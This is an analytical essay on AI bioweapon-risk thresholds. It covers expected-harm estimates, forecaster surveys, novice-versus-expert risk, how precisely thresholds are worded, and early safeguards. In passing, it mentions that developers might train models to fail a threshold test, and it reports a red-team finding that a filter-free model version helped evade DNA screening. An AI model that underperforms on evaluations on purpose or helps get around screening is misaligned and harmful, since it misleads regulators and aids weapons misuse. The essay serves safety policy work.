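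Acting on doubt has the less obvious drawback that nobody may find out how little skill an operator needs to get dangerous capabilities out of a model. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant protections are in place. That is a reasonable use of its staff, but other people still need the answer, because the developer of a comparable open-weight model can't rely on the same protections.

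### Converting skill into expected harm

A threshold should depend partly on how much harm follows from crossing it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for GovAI, Luca Righetti tried to estimate this for an AI system that raises the share of STEM graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become.

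In outline, the calculation is

P ≈ N × w × s

expected deaths per year = P × D

where N is the number of people able to make the virus, w is the share of them who try to use it in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does. The first line works as long as P, the annual chance of an epidemic, is small.

Righetti estimated that P would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives a D of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The damage figure implies about $8 million per death, close to the values governments use to weigh safety rules.

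The 12,000 deaths are an average over many years, most of which would have no such epidemic. A small change in the assumed size of the worst epidemics would change that average a great deal.

The least certain input is probably w. Hardly anyone has attempted a biological attack on this scale, and nobody knows whether science graduates would attempt one as often as the people who could already do it. If the newly capable graduates were a tenth as likely to try, the increase would fall to about 1,200 deaths and $10 billion a year. The value of s also has to cover every step of an attack after making the virus.

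The 10-point rise is also an assumption, which the laboratory evidence neither supports nor excludes. The upper end of the confidence interval from the Active Site trial is 2.62 times the control group's success rate of 6.6%, which would be a rise of almost 11 points.

### What forecasters expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

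Most of the experts expected that to take until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, before the study came out. The experts' median estimate fell back to 0.4% with mandatory screening of DNA orders and well-protected closed models.

The fivefold rise is close to Righetti's nearly sevenfold rise, but the two aren't independent measurements of the same thing. The experts were predicting the effect of a test score, and the laboratory trial later suggested that a model with such a score may not help novices much in practice. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked about a strong laboratory result instead and found a smaller rise, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

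That is odd, since a successful laboratory trial should be more worrying than a high score on a written test. It may be because the groups and questions differed. If that doesn't explain it, forecasts like these could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and a policy shouldn't depend on whether the risk is 0.7% or 1.5%.

### Novices or experts

Critics of novice thresholds argue that companies should focus on experts instead. Experts already have most of the necessary skills, so they need less help to succeed and would probably become more dangerous first. They could also do more damage, for example by designing a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. Defenders reply that there are so many more novices that even a small improvement in their chances of success could matter more.

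Both arguments can be right, depending on the numbers. This invented example assumes that AI has a much larger effect on experts and that a successful expert causes ten times as much harm.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Success without AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success with AI | 1.1% | 40% |
| Harm per success | 1 | 10 |
| Added expected harm, if one in a million tries | 0.1 | 0.02 |

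Novices add five times as much expected harm as experts, even though AI raises novices' success rate by only one percentage point. But if experts were ten times as likely to try, they would add 0.2 and novices would still add 0.1. In this example, experts add more expected harm than novices once their combined advantage in willingness and damage exceeds 50-fold.

The comparison between novices and experts also changes if novices gain less. If both are equally willing to do harm, the two groups add the same amount of harm when AI raises novices' success rate by 0.2 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A trial with the usual 80% power would need about 6,200 people per arm to detect a change that small, roughly 80 times as many as Active Site had. A trial that finds no uplift among novices therefore can't show that experts are the greater danger.

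The direct evidence that AI helps experts with weapons is currently stronger than the evidence that it helps non-experts. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, specialists' plans got higher feasibility ratings than non-experts' plans, although the specialists graded their own. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. The report shows that some trained people's use worried a developer enough to block it, but not how much the model helped them or what they intended.

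The record of biological attacks is mostly evidence of who was able to attack, and much weaker evidence of who would attack if the skill were no longer needed. The FBI concluded that an experienced biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, recruited trained scientists. These cases also seem to favour the critics, but untrained people had little chance of succeeding then.

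The argument from numbers justifies keeping a novice threshold for known weapons, because even a gain too small to measure could matter. The argument is weak for novel weapons as long as novices can't design one even with the model's help. Anthropic and OpenAI are right to have separate thresholds for the two cases. The EU code covers both in one sentence by counting either lower barriers or greater impact.

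The dispute also affects which protections make sense. When Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in May 2025, it reasoned that the novice threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared bypass was more likely to cause this than a theft. If the main danger is one capable team, a single stolen copy could be enough. For novel weapons, Anthropic therefore recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers.

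Giving verified biologists a less restricted model helps useful research and adds little risk if novices are the main danger. But if experts are the main danger, the exemption goes to the people who could do the most harm. Verification can confirm where someone works but can't reliably reveal what they intend, so monitoring has to continue after a scientist gets access.

### Whether the wording is precise enough to enforce

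*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the biology threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10 million people with a basic technical background, that is the difference between 1,000 people and all 10 million.

"Novice" is vague too. Graduates in mechanical engineering and microbiology both have STEM degrees, but probably only the microbiologist has grown cells. OpenAI's phrase, "basic relevant technical background", seems to exclude the engineer, while Anthropic's example seems to include both. A company could test whichever group gave the more convenient result and still claim to have followed its policy.

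The existing trials could be used to argue either that AI provides "significant help" or that it doesn't. A regulator could cite novices' large gains on written biology tasks, while a company could cite the laboratory workflow, where AI made no clear difference.

A more precise version might define a model as crossing the threshold if at least 10% of science graduates without laboratory training complete a named proxy task with the model within eight weeks, and if that rate is at least five percentage points higher than with the baseline tools. An outside body could check this. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but people could debate them openly.

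A precise threshold, such as 10% of graduates succeeding at a proxy task, also creates problems. Companies might train models to fail the task, or release a model that enables 9% of graduates to complete it. The trial would take months, and a 10% success rate on the proxy could correspond to almost any rate on the real weapon. New research could also quickly make specific methods outdated, which is partly why in 2024 Anthropic dropped fixed rules such as a sixfold safety buffer and a set share of computing for elicitation.

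This vagueness matters more under California's law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state can therefore punish a company more easily for skipping a promised test than for interpreting "significant" generously, and a company that makes fewer specific promises has fewer it can be punished for breaking.

Clear promises are useful because outsiders can notice when a company doesn't keep them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's own Risk Report disclosed the 11-month gap in filtering. Records make it easy to check a rule about when filters must run, but not a rule about whether a model significantly helps novices.

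The best compromise is probably to keep the broad threshold and add specific tests that automatically trigger stronger safeguards. A company could still apply them for other reasons, but it couldn't use its own judgement to dismiss a failed test.

### Whether safeguards should come before the evidence

Trials take too long to be the basis for most release decisions. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released it 22 days later. Active Site's participants spent more than twice that long in the laboratory.

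Even a short test can improve existing safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting around DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The full public configuration had blocked every such request throughout, so the change mainly protects against people who get past the filters or have an exemption.

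Righetti's estimate gives a rough idea of what early protection is worth. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of producing the 10-point rise, and safeguards would prevent half of the resulting harm. The expected benefit is

0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion a year

If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, the benefit is about half that. That still justifies considerable spending, though every number in the calculation is very uncertain.

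However, filters hinder honest scientists, some of whom work on vaccines and other defences. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These drawbacks recur with every model, including the many that would never have helped anyone build a weapon.

A developer can reasonably start with strong safeguards on a hosted model and relax them if a trial finds no uplift. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so they need the evidence before they release it.

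*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making early action less dependent on a company's discretion by keeping the current thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has removed. For example, if novices could reliably learn from a later model which materials to use for cloning, a common obstacle in the Active Site trial, a company could tighten its cloning filters at once, without waiting to see whether novices could finish the rest of the workflow.
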